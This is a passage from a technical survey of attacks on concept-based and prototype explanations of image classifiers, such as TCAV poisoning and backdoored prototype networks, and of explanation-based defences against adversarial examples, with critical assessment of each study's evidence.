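Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked TCAV through its concept images. Their "token pushing" attack changes each concept image slightly, so that its activations move towards a chosen point $\mu$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f(x_i + \delta) - \mu\big\|.$$

To make a concept look unimportant, the attacker sets $\mu$ to the average activations of unrelated images. To make it look important, the attacker uses the average for another concept that does matter to the class.

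In the zebra example, suppose the attack lowers the striped images' average in the first unit from 5 to 1 and leaves their average in the second at 4. The vector becomes (0, 1), and the four sensitivities become 1, −1, 1 and −2. The TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5, which suggests that stripes don't matter, even though the network and the zebra photographs haven't changed.

Brown and Kvinge used 40 striped images from a public collection of textures and changed each colour value by at most 8/255 in 20 steps of PGD. They computed TCAV for an InceptionV1 network with 70 different sets of 50 random images. The table shows a version of the score that also accounts for the size of the sensitivities. The last column gives the range over attacks aimed at different layers.

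| Layer that TCAV examined | Original images | Images with random noise | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

An attack aimed at one layer therefore also worked when TCAV examined another. In the reverse attack, Brown and Kvinge moved pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures towards the average for a honeycombed texture. All three concepts then appeared more important to the class "honeycomb" in every layer tested. The effect was sometimes small. For one class of snake, the importance of "scaly" barely fell in one layer.

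The attacker needs read and write access to the concept images and a copy of the network or a substitute. The attacker doesn't need access to the classified photographs or write access to the classifier. Perturbations made with InceptionV1 also lowered the "striped" score for two other networks, a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, in all but one of the layers tested. Because many people may reuse the same small set of concept images, tampering with it once can affect many audits.

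Brown and Kvinge describe an attacker who wants a reliable stop-sign classifier taken out of use. By changing the example images, the attacker could make "red" seem irrelevant to the classifier, or "blue sky" seem important. A developer could use the same method to hide a shortcut from an auditor.

TCAV's significance test offers little protection because it replaces the random images but uses the same altered concept images every time, so the wrong score is consistent across runs. Kim and colleagues also suggested checking a vector by synthesising a picture that strongly activates it. Brown and Kvinge tried this and found that the pictures for attacked vectors still resembled stripes, honeycombs or scales, apart from unnatural colours. In this test the attack targeted a later layer than the ones they visualised, so the check might work better on the targeted layer.

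The attack can also affect other methods that, like TCAV, fit a linear boundary to example images. For example, faceted feature visualisation synthesises a picture of what a neuron responds to and steers it towards a concept. Two ordinary runs produced sets of pictures that were 0.26 apart on a measure of difference, while attacked runs were 1.34 to 1.39 away from the ordinary ones. But random noise on the concept images gave distances of 1.14 to 1.21, so this method seems fragile even without an attacker. For TCAV, noise made a large difference in only one of the four layers, and the attack did much more damage.

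### Prototype networks and what counts as similar

A prototype network builds its reference images into the classifier. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). An ordinary network first turns the photograph into a grid of feature lists, one for each patch. A prototype $p_j$ is a stored list of the same kind. As *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains, the model calculates the squared distance between the prototype and every patch. A small distance gives a high similarity:

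$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{score of class } c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j,$$

where $z$ runs over the patches, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $w_{cj}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for class $c$. If the patch closest to a "gull's head" prototype has a squared distance of 0.1, the similarity is about 2.4. At a squared distance of 1 it would be about 0.7.

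During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of its class. The model can therefore show that patch as a reason for its prediction, and the similarity it reports is a term in the class score. Chen, Li and colleagues found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as albatross heads or the yellow wing stripes of a warbler.

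The model, however, measures similarity between feature lists, while a person compares the pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, call this difference a semantic gap and showed in two experiments that it can make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading. One experiment used crafted noise and the other traces of JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink image files. Compression alters fine detail that a person hardly notices, so two beaks can look as alike as before even though their feature lists have become less similar. The compression result is more worrying for everyday use because the problem could arise without an attacker.

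### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars* (2025), Baniecki and Biecek replaced every prototype in a bird classifier with a patch from a car photograph. The classifier was ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer and trained on the bird species of CUB. For each prototype, they found the patch with the most similar features in a dataset of car photographs and replaced the prototype's features with those of the patch. They then retrained the model, including the weights that connect prototypes to classes.

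The table gives accuracy on birds for three versions of the transformer. The third column gives the results when the projection step used car images during training. For comparison, the last column uses prototypes from 13 bird species that are not in CUB.

| Transformer | Original prototypes (%) | Cars in training (%) | Cars substituted (%) | Other birds substituted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 68.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
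| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 77.1 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 |

The best model lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but its explanations were now statements such as "this bird's eye looks like that car headlight". In one of the other models, that match scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. Blue birds matched blue car parts, and black wings matched black doors.

The class layer needs directions in feature space that together separate the species, and the search picks car patches whose features lie close to the original prototypes. Retraining then corrects for the remaining difference. The network that produces the features was trained on birds throughout, so the result doesn't mean that the model recognises birds by their resemblance to cars in any ordinary sense.

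It does show that good accuracy is no evidence that the displayed patches are sensible reasons. The explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since the model does compute these similarities. Patches from cars would fool nobody, but patches from other birds would look plausible, and they lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by less than two points. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find a resemblance between two small patches once a model presents the patches as similar.

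### A backdoor that the prototypes don't show

Some prototype networks, such as PIP-Net, have no projection step. PIP-Net learns its prototypes without tying them to stored patches and illustrates them afterwards with the nearest patches from a set of images. The substitution doesn't work on it, so Baniecki and Biecek planted a backdoor instead. They trained the model further on medical images with a small trigger patch in one corner and the opposite label. They used four triggers, each of which could appear in any corner.

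The "disguising" attack uses a loss term to keep the features of a triggered image close to those of the same image without the trigger, so the explanation stays nearly the same while the diagnosis changes. The "red herring" attack drops this term, so the explanation can also change and offer convincing but false evidence for the new diagnosis. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-T, the easiest network to attack.

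| Attack | Images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Triggered images with a changed prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | Skin lesions | 87.6 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Disguising | Bone X-rays | 82.6 | 80.2 | 83.6 |
| Red herring | Skin lesions | 87.6 | 87.6 | 97.3 |
| Red herring | Bone X-rays | 82.6 | 82.2 | 95.8 |

With two older networks, the attacks changed 75% to 91% of predictions and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.4 points. Sometimes the disguise failed and the explanation highlighted the trigger. This happened mostly with one particular trigger or corner.

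Looking through all the prototypes would not expose the backdoor, because the images that illustrate them contain no triggers. An auditor would have to come across a triggered image and notice that its explanation doesn't account for the new diagnosis.

### Whether concept bottlenecks are safer

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. Such a model has no projection step, so an attacker can't swap its concepts for car patches. Its concepts also have names and labels, so a person can compare "has a hooked beak" with the photograph more easily than an unnamed heatmap. Baniecki and Biecek expect this to make backdoors easier to discover.

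The first point holds for the substitution attack, but the second is untested. Baniecki and Biecek did not attack a bottleneck model, and they note that nobody had yet studied backdoors in such models. Sinha and colleagues showed that small changes to an image can also make a bottleneck model predict the wrong concepts.

The risk also depends on how the model gets its concepts. A bottleneck trained on labels for each image has no separate set of reference images at test time, though someone could tamper with the labels. The post-hoc bottleneck that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested gets its concepts from concept activation vectors. Altering the example images before the vectors are computed would probably distort the bottleneck in the same way as TCAV, and the distortion would also affect the predictions.

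### Checking the reference images

The meaning of all these explanations depends on reference images that readers seldom examine. The striped images define "striped", the segments define an ACE concept, and the stored or nearest patches define a prototype. If these images are altered, badly chosen or missing an important case, the interpretation can be wrong even when the calculation is correct. Baniecki and Biecek cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that the choice of reference dataset strongly affects concept explanations even without tampering.

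Brown and Kvinge call for securing concept images as carefully as training data and models. Comparing the files with a trusted copy would reveal changes made after collection, but not before. A more general check is to collect a second set of concept images from an independent source and recompute the score. In the zebra example, new pictures of stripes would bring the score back from 0.5 to about 0.75. A disagreement between the two scores would show that the score is unreliable, but it wouldn't prove an attack, since two untampered sets can also give different scores.

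For prototype networks, Baniecki and Biecek suggest adapting ProtoPDebug, a tool that lets people correct a model's prototypes, though they did not test it against their attacks. They also point to measures of whether an explanation is stable and complete. PIP-Net's safeguard, which should make it abstain on unfamiliar images, did not work in their tests: models trained on skin lesions or X-rays classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

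## Explanations used to detect or remove adversarial attacks

Explanations can also help detect an attack. Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a gull "container ship". If a part detector or a set of concept scores still picks up the beak and wings, these don't fit the label. A defender can measure how well the detected parts or concepts fit the label and reject any image where the fit is too poor.

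Checking whether an image's label matches its explanation detects an attack only if the attack changes the label without changing the explanation to match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can control the label and the saliency map together, so the check's value depends on how much harder it makes the attack. A detector can also fail by rejecting unattacked images. Its detection rate is the share of attacked images it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of unattacked images it rejects.

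### Face attributes as a check on identity

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector called AmI for VGG-Face, a network that identifies the person in a photograph. They reasoned that the network recognises an ordinary face by its eyes, nose and mouth, while an attack works through neurons that don't correspond to anything a person would notice. Amplifying the neurons for facial attributes should therefore change the network's answer for an attacked face but not for an ordinary one.

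Two tests identify the neurons for an attribute such as the nose. The first pastes other people's noses onto a face and keeps the neurons in each layer whose activation changes by more than the layer's median. The second pastes the original nose onto other faces and keeps the neurons whose activation changes by no more than the median. Neurons that pass both tests are called the "witnesses" of the nose. Each attribute has fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

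AmI runs a second copy of the network in which each witness with activation $v$ gets the larger value

$$v' = \epsilon v + \big(1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\big)\,v.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations, $\epsilon$ is 1.15 and $\beta$ is 60. With these settings, a witness's activation increases by 18% if it is two standard deviations above the minimum. AmI weakens other neurons that are more active than the average witness. In some layers, it also trims the edges of their activation maps and stretches the rest back to full size. If the two copies predict different people, AmI rejects the image.

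Tao and colleagues tested their detector, AmI, on seven kinds of attack, including pasted patches, patterned glasses and changes spread over the whole picture. AmI detected 94% of the attacked images on average and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary faces. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that reduces colour depth and smooths the image, detected 55% and wrongly rejected 23.32%.

A false-positive rate of 9.91% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 photographs were attacks, AmI would catch 94 of them and reject about 9,900 ordinary photographs, so fewer than one in 100 rejected photographs would be an attack.

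It is also unclear how much of the detection depends on facial attributes. Strengthening the witnesses without weakening the other neurons caught only 8% to 19% of the patch and glasses attacks. Weakening the other neurons, which includes the trimming, caught 71% to 97%. Since almost every neuron is a non-witness, the trimming distorts nearly all of each layer it applies to. AmI may therefore partly test whether a prediction stays the same under a general distortion, as feature squeezing does. None of the ablations isolates the effect of the trimming.

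### Repeating the attack until both networks agree

Carlini (2019) answers the title question of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* with a one-word abstract, "No". He didn't need an adaptive attack. He picked a wrong identity at random, made a high-confidence adversarial example for the original network while ignoring AmI, and checked whether AmI's second network made the same mistake. If it didn't, he tried again.

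This succeeded for every image, after a median of 25 attempts. Each pixel value changed by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Tao and colleagues gave him this limit privately because their paper doesn't state one. AmI detected 0% of the attack images, although it rejects some ordinary faces.

The two detection rates are roughly consistent if every attempt has the same chance of passing. A median of 25 attempts then implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would reject about 97% of single attempts, close to the rate that Tao and colleagues reported. This is a rough estimate, because some faces are surely easier to attack than others. But an attacker with a copy of both networks can make all the failed attempts in private and submit only the image that passes. Carlini expected an attack aimed at both networks to be much more efficient, though he didn't run one.

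### A defence that depends on one setting

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz partly defended AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023). They objected that Carlini had counted only missed attacks, and found that AmI detected his kind of adversarial example once they lowered $\beta$ from 60 to 5. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more, so the witness in the example above would grow by 48% instead of 18%.

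Their other results count against AmI. With $\beta$ at the published value of 60, they detected 19% and 40% of the attacks in two sets of patch attacks, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. They could match the published rates only by choosing a separate $\beta$ between 8 and 19 for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

Ma and Ye, two of the three researchers, later published fuller counts in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), which sorts the images from Carlini's attack code by each network's output.

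| Original network | AmI's second network | Images with $\beta = 60$ | Images with $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Gives the same answer | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Gives a different answer | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Gives the same wrong answer | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Gives a different answer | 10 | 1,320 |

With $\beta = 5$, AmI caught all 1,320 successful attacks. It also rejected 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the original network still classified correctly. These images were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, so the 92% isn't an ordinary false-positive rate. But if the second network changes correct answers this often, AmI would probably reject most ordinary faces too, which would explain why it caught every attack.

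Carlini was also right to focus on missed attacks, since an attacker needs only one image to pass. AmI failed against non-adaptive attacks, and none of these studies tested it against an adaptive one, since neither follow-up attacked both networks together.

### Comparing detected parts with expected parts

AmI looks for the mismatch inside the network under attack. *UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second network, a part detector based on the standard segmentation model Mask R-CNN and trained on outlines of parts such as wheels, beaks and legs. UnMask compares the parts this detector finds in the image with the parts that the predicted class should have.

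For example, an attack makes the classifier label a bicycle "bird". A bird should have a beak, wings and a tail, but the detector finds wheels, a frame and pedals. The overlap is zero, so UnMask flags the image and changes the label to "bicycle", the class that best fits the detected parts. UnMask thus classifies by parts only when the ordinary classifier seems to be wrong.

In the best case, UnMask detected 96.75% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 9.66%. It correctly classified up to 93% of images attacked with PGD. Freitas and colleagues report that its accuracy was on average 31.18% higher than that of adversarial training over eight combinations of attack and strength.

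In all these tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but didn't know about UnMask. The attacks therefore never targeted the part detector, and a change made to fool one network often has little effect on another. This also makes the comparison with adversarial training hard to interpret, because adversarial training is meant to withstand an attacker who knows the defence.

Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulating all of an object's parts is much harder than changing one label. This is plausible for a bicycle and a bird. However, the part detector is a neural network trained on clean images, so it is probably as easy to attack as the part models without adversarial training. PGD could raise the "bird" score and the scores for bird parts at the same time.

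The attacker can also choose a wrong class with similar parts. In UnMask's list, cows and sheep both have ears, eyes, a head, horns, legs and a muzzle. An attack that makes the classifier label a cow as a sheep would leave little mismatch to detect, even if the part detector worked perfectly.

### What an attack changes inside the network

Detecting attacks from a network's internal features assumes that some trace of the true object survives in them. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) examined how far attacks alter these features. They took 50 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes, such as fire truck, zebra and banana, and attacked each photograph to make it classified as each of the other seven classes. Using three gradient attacks and five networks, they produced 42,000 attacked images. They added 400 images with a patch designed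 to make networks classify them as "banana".

They then compared the activations for each photograph before and after the attack using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity fell slowly in early layers and steeply in later ones. In the last layers of a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet, it was close to 0.2 for PGD and a similar attack.

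To see what had changed, Mikriukov and colleagues split the activations into a small number of recurring directions. If $A$ lists the activations at every position in a set of images, they looked for matrices with

$$A \approx WM,$$

where each row of $M$ is a direction, or concept, and $W$ records how strongly it appears at each position. These concepts come from the data and needn't correspond to anything with a name. The attacks changed existing concepts and introduced new ones.

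The same method can split the change that an attack causes in the activations into separate directions. Only some of these directions accounted for the attack's success, and they depended mainly on the target class. Attacks towards "banana" changed the activations in similar directions whether the original image showed a fire truck or a zebra, and different attack methods also used similar directions. A defender could try to recognise these directions, though an attacker who knew of this could look for others.

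Given these results, detectors that use concepts from a network's last layers may miss attacks. In those layers, an attacked image of a fire truck may already have the features that the network associates with bananas, so its concepts could match the wrong label. Comparing early and late layers might work better.

Preliminary experiments with CLIP suggest the same. They applied linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a layer's activations, to pictures of fruit and vegetables. When an attack made CLIP classify a lemon as a tomato, the output of the "sphere" probe rose in the last layer of the image encoder and that of the probe for an oval shape fell. The "sphere" output hardly changed in the first and middle layers. During an attack from lemon to banana, the "yellow" output stayed the same, as expected for a colour both fruits share.

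A detector could therefore look for concepts that appear only in the last layers. But the evidence is a few example images, and the "sphere" probe was also less accurate in early layers on ordinary pictures, so its output may have stayed flat there because it measured the concept poorly. The evidence also doesn't include an adaptive attack, in which an attacker could add a penalty for disagreement between layers.

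*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes ConceptLens, a framework that uses a separate model trained on images and text instead of reading the attacked network. The user supplies a description, such as an aeroplane with its wings and body in the sky. ConceptLens measures how well the image matches the description, how confidently the model predicts each concept and where in the image the model's attention falls. It marks the image as suspicious if these measures shift.

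Chang and colleagues also apply the method to poisoned training data and biased outputs, and say that it is not a defence in itself. The separate model, ALBEF, is openly available, so an attacker could include it in the search for a perturbation. A high detection rate would be weak evidence of security unless the method had been tested against attacks that did this.

### Blurring the concepts behind a patch

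A patch attack can change a small region of an image by any amount, and an attacker can print the patch as a sticker. The network must respond strongly to the patch for it to outweigh the rest of the image. In *Concept-Based Masking*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) try to use this strong response to defend the network, by blurring whatever influences the prediction most.

The defence uses CRAFT, a concept method that Fel and colleagues published in 2023, to find the influential regions. CRAFT collects images that the network assigns to a class and splits their activations into concepts, much as Mikriukov and colleagues did. It then ranks the concepts by how much of the variation in the prediction each accounts for. For a new image, the defence takes the two highest-ranked concepts of the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. The network then classifies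 the blurred image.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, defends against adversarial patches by covering different regions of the image with masks in turn and comparing the predictions. If the masks are large enough, at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The defender has to know roughly how large the patch can be, but for certain images the method can prove that no patch up to that size can change the final prediction.

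Mehrotra and colleagues tested both on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50. The table shows how often each defence recovered the right answer. The attacked images include only those where the patch fooled the undefended network, so that network scores zero on them by definition.

| Defence | Clean images (%) | Patch covers 1% (%) | Patch covers 2% (%) | Patch covers 3% (%) |
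|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| Concept masking | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 95.9 |

Concept masking is ahead of PatchCleanser by 2 to 6 percentage points on attacked images and by 1 point on clean ones, without being given the patch size. The lead may be partly due to the setup. Mehrotra and colleagues reduced PatchCleanser's setting for the number of masks from six to three. With fewer masks, each has to be larger to cover every position, so it hides more of the object. They also seem to have chosen their own method's settings using the same images they report results on.

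The defence's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. Blurring 2% of the pixels for each concept instead of 5% lowered accuracy on attacked images to between 52% and 62%. The results for 1% and 2% are almost identical, as are those for 3% and 4%, 5% and 6%, and so on, as expected if the concept maps are 7 by 7 grids in which each cell covers about 2% of the image. A patch that overlaps several cells would then survive when the defence blurs only one cell per concept.

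Using more concepts also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 95.4% with two concepts to 91.2% with five, when 10% of the pixels were blurred for each concept. The defence blurs some of the best evidence for the predicted class even when there is no patch. A network can still tell a church from a petrol pump with a tenth of the image blurred, but it might not be able to tell two breeds of terrier apart.

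Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks and that an attacker could design a patch to manipulate the concepts. Such a patch might act through several lower-ranked concepts and avoid the top two. They say that SentiNet, an earlier defence that uses saliency maps to find suspicious regions, is vulnerable to adaptive attacks. PatchCleanser's proof covers attackers who know how it works. Mehrotra and colleagues' defence lacks that guarantee, and its gain of a few points of accuracy against attackers unaware of it doesn't make up for this.

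### Adversarial training guided by a saliency map

Explanations can also change how a network trains, which avoids the need for a detector. Ordinary adversarial training allows the same perturbation at every pixel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, give less to pixels that seem to matter less. Their method, PART, computes a Grad-CAM map during training and multiplies the perturbation by a mask:

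$$\tilde{x} = x + m \odot \delta, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the map highlights pixel } i,\\ \epsilon^{\text{low}}/\epsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

By default, $\epsilon^{\text{low}}$ is $\epsilon - 1/255$, so with a budget of 8/255, the attack can change highlighted pixels by up to 8/255 and the rest by up to 7/255. The first 20 passes through the data use ordinary adversarial training, because the maps of an untrained network are unreliable.

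The idea came from a pilot experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers divided each image into quarters and trained two ResNet-18 networks, each with a budget of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 46.75% to 47.69%. The total budget was the same, so its location seems to matter, though a difference of about one point between two networks is weak evidence.

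Zhang and colleagues report that PART notably improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets of small images, with little or no loss of robustness, including under adaptive attacks. These attacks are a more demanding test than those used in the original studies of AmI, UnMask and concept masking.

The gain may not come entirely from the saliency map. If the map highlights 40% of a picture, the average budget falls from 8/255 to 7.4/255, and training against weaker attacks usually raises clean accuracy anyway. Ordinary adversarial training at 7.4/255 would be the fairest baseline. Zhang and colleagues also show that Grad-CAM maps for PART's networks are more concentrated on the object, such as a horse, but Grad-CAM had guided the training, so maps from a different method would be a better check.

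### Attacking a rule instead of a class

PART uses an explanation to decide where the training attack may act. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed using concepts to decide what it should achieve. They start from rules that a sensible classifier should obey, such as

$$\text{red} \wedge \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}.$$

The attack searches for a small change to the image that breaks the rule, so that the network classifies the sign as red and octagonal but not as a stop sign. Retraining on such images should lead the network to associate the concepts with the class. A linear classifier for each concept, attached to a hidden layer, produces the concept scores. The network's own weights stay fixed.

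PGD works by reducing a number, so true and false are replaced with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the version used for the image experiments, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. The rule above means "not both red and octagonal, or a stop sign". The scores in the table are invented.

| Image | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of the rule |
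|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The class score falls but the concepts remain | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The class score and "red" both fall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both altered images would count as successes for an ordinary attack. Only the first counts for the new one, because in the second the network no longer detects that the sign is red, so the rule doesn't apply. Other rules allow attacks that ordinary methods would miss. For example, under the rule that a sign without eight corners isn't a stop sign, the attack can remove the concept "octagonal" while the label stays "stop sign", much like the concept attacks of Sinha and colleagues.

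Dankworth and Schwalbe show that, for rules of the first kind, the outputs that count as a success are a subset of those that count for an ordinary attack, because they must meet an added condition. They hope the smaller set will make the attack more efficient, but a smaller set can also be harder to reach, and the attacker still has to search the same space of images.

The 2025 paper made a proposal but reported no experiments. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on handwritten digits and German traffic signs in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a longer paper with the same main title. They also made a biased set of traffic signs by pasting a small coloured rectangle into the pictures of each class, which gave the network a shortcut. They retrained five kinds of network on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with either PGD or the rule attack.

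The table shows results for the biased signs. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Network | Clean images, no retraining | Clean, PGD retraining | Clean, rule retraining | PGD images, PGD retraining | PGD images, rule retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.794 |
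| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

On clean images, rule retraining scored 0.005 to 0.020 higher than PGD retraining on three networks and the same on two. Dankworth and colleagues call the improvement on the larger models significant, but only the vision transformer's gain of 0.013 is clearly larger than the variation between the five training runs. The ResNet-8 gained 0.020, but its scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between runs. PGD retraining, which uses no concepts, also produced nearly all of the recovery from the shortcut.

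A control experiment gives the rules a little more support. When the researchers reversed the attack to make the network obey the rules more closely, retraining no longer beat PGD by any meaningful amount on the vision transformer or the ResNet-8. The direction of the rule attack therefore seems to matter slightly.

On images attacked with PGD, rule retraining did worse than PGD retraining on all five networks, by 0.21 for the vision transformer. PGD retraining has an advantage here because it prepares a network for this attack. The scores are surprisingly high for a perturbation limit of 0.3, which is about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The researchers may have generated the PGD images by attacking the networks before retraining, and attacking each retrained network directly would be a much harder test. They left attacks other than PGD to future work.
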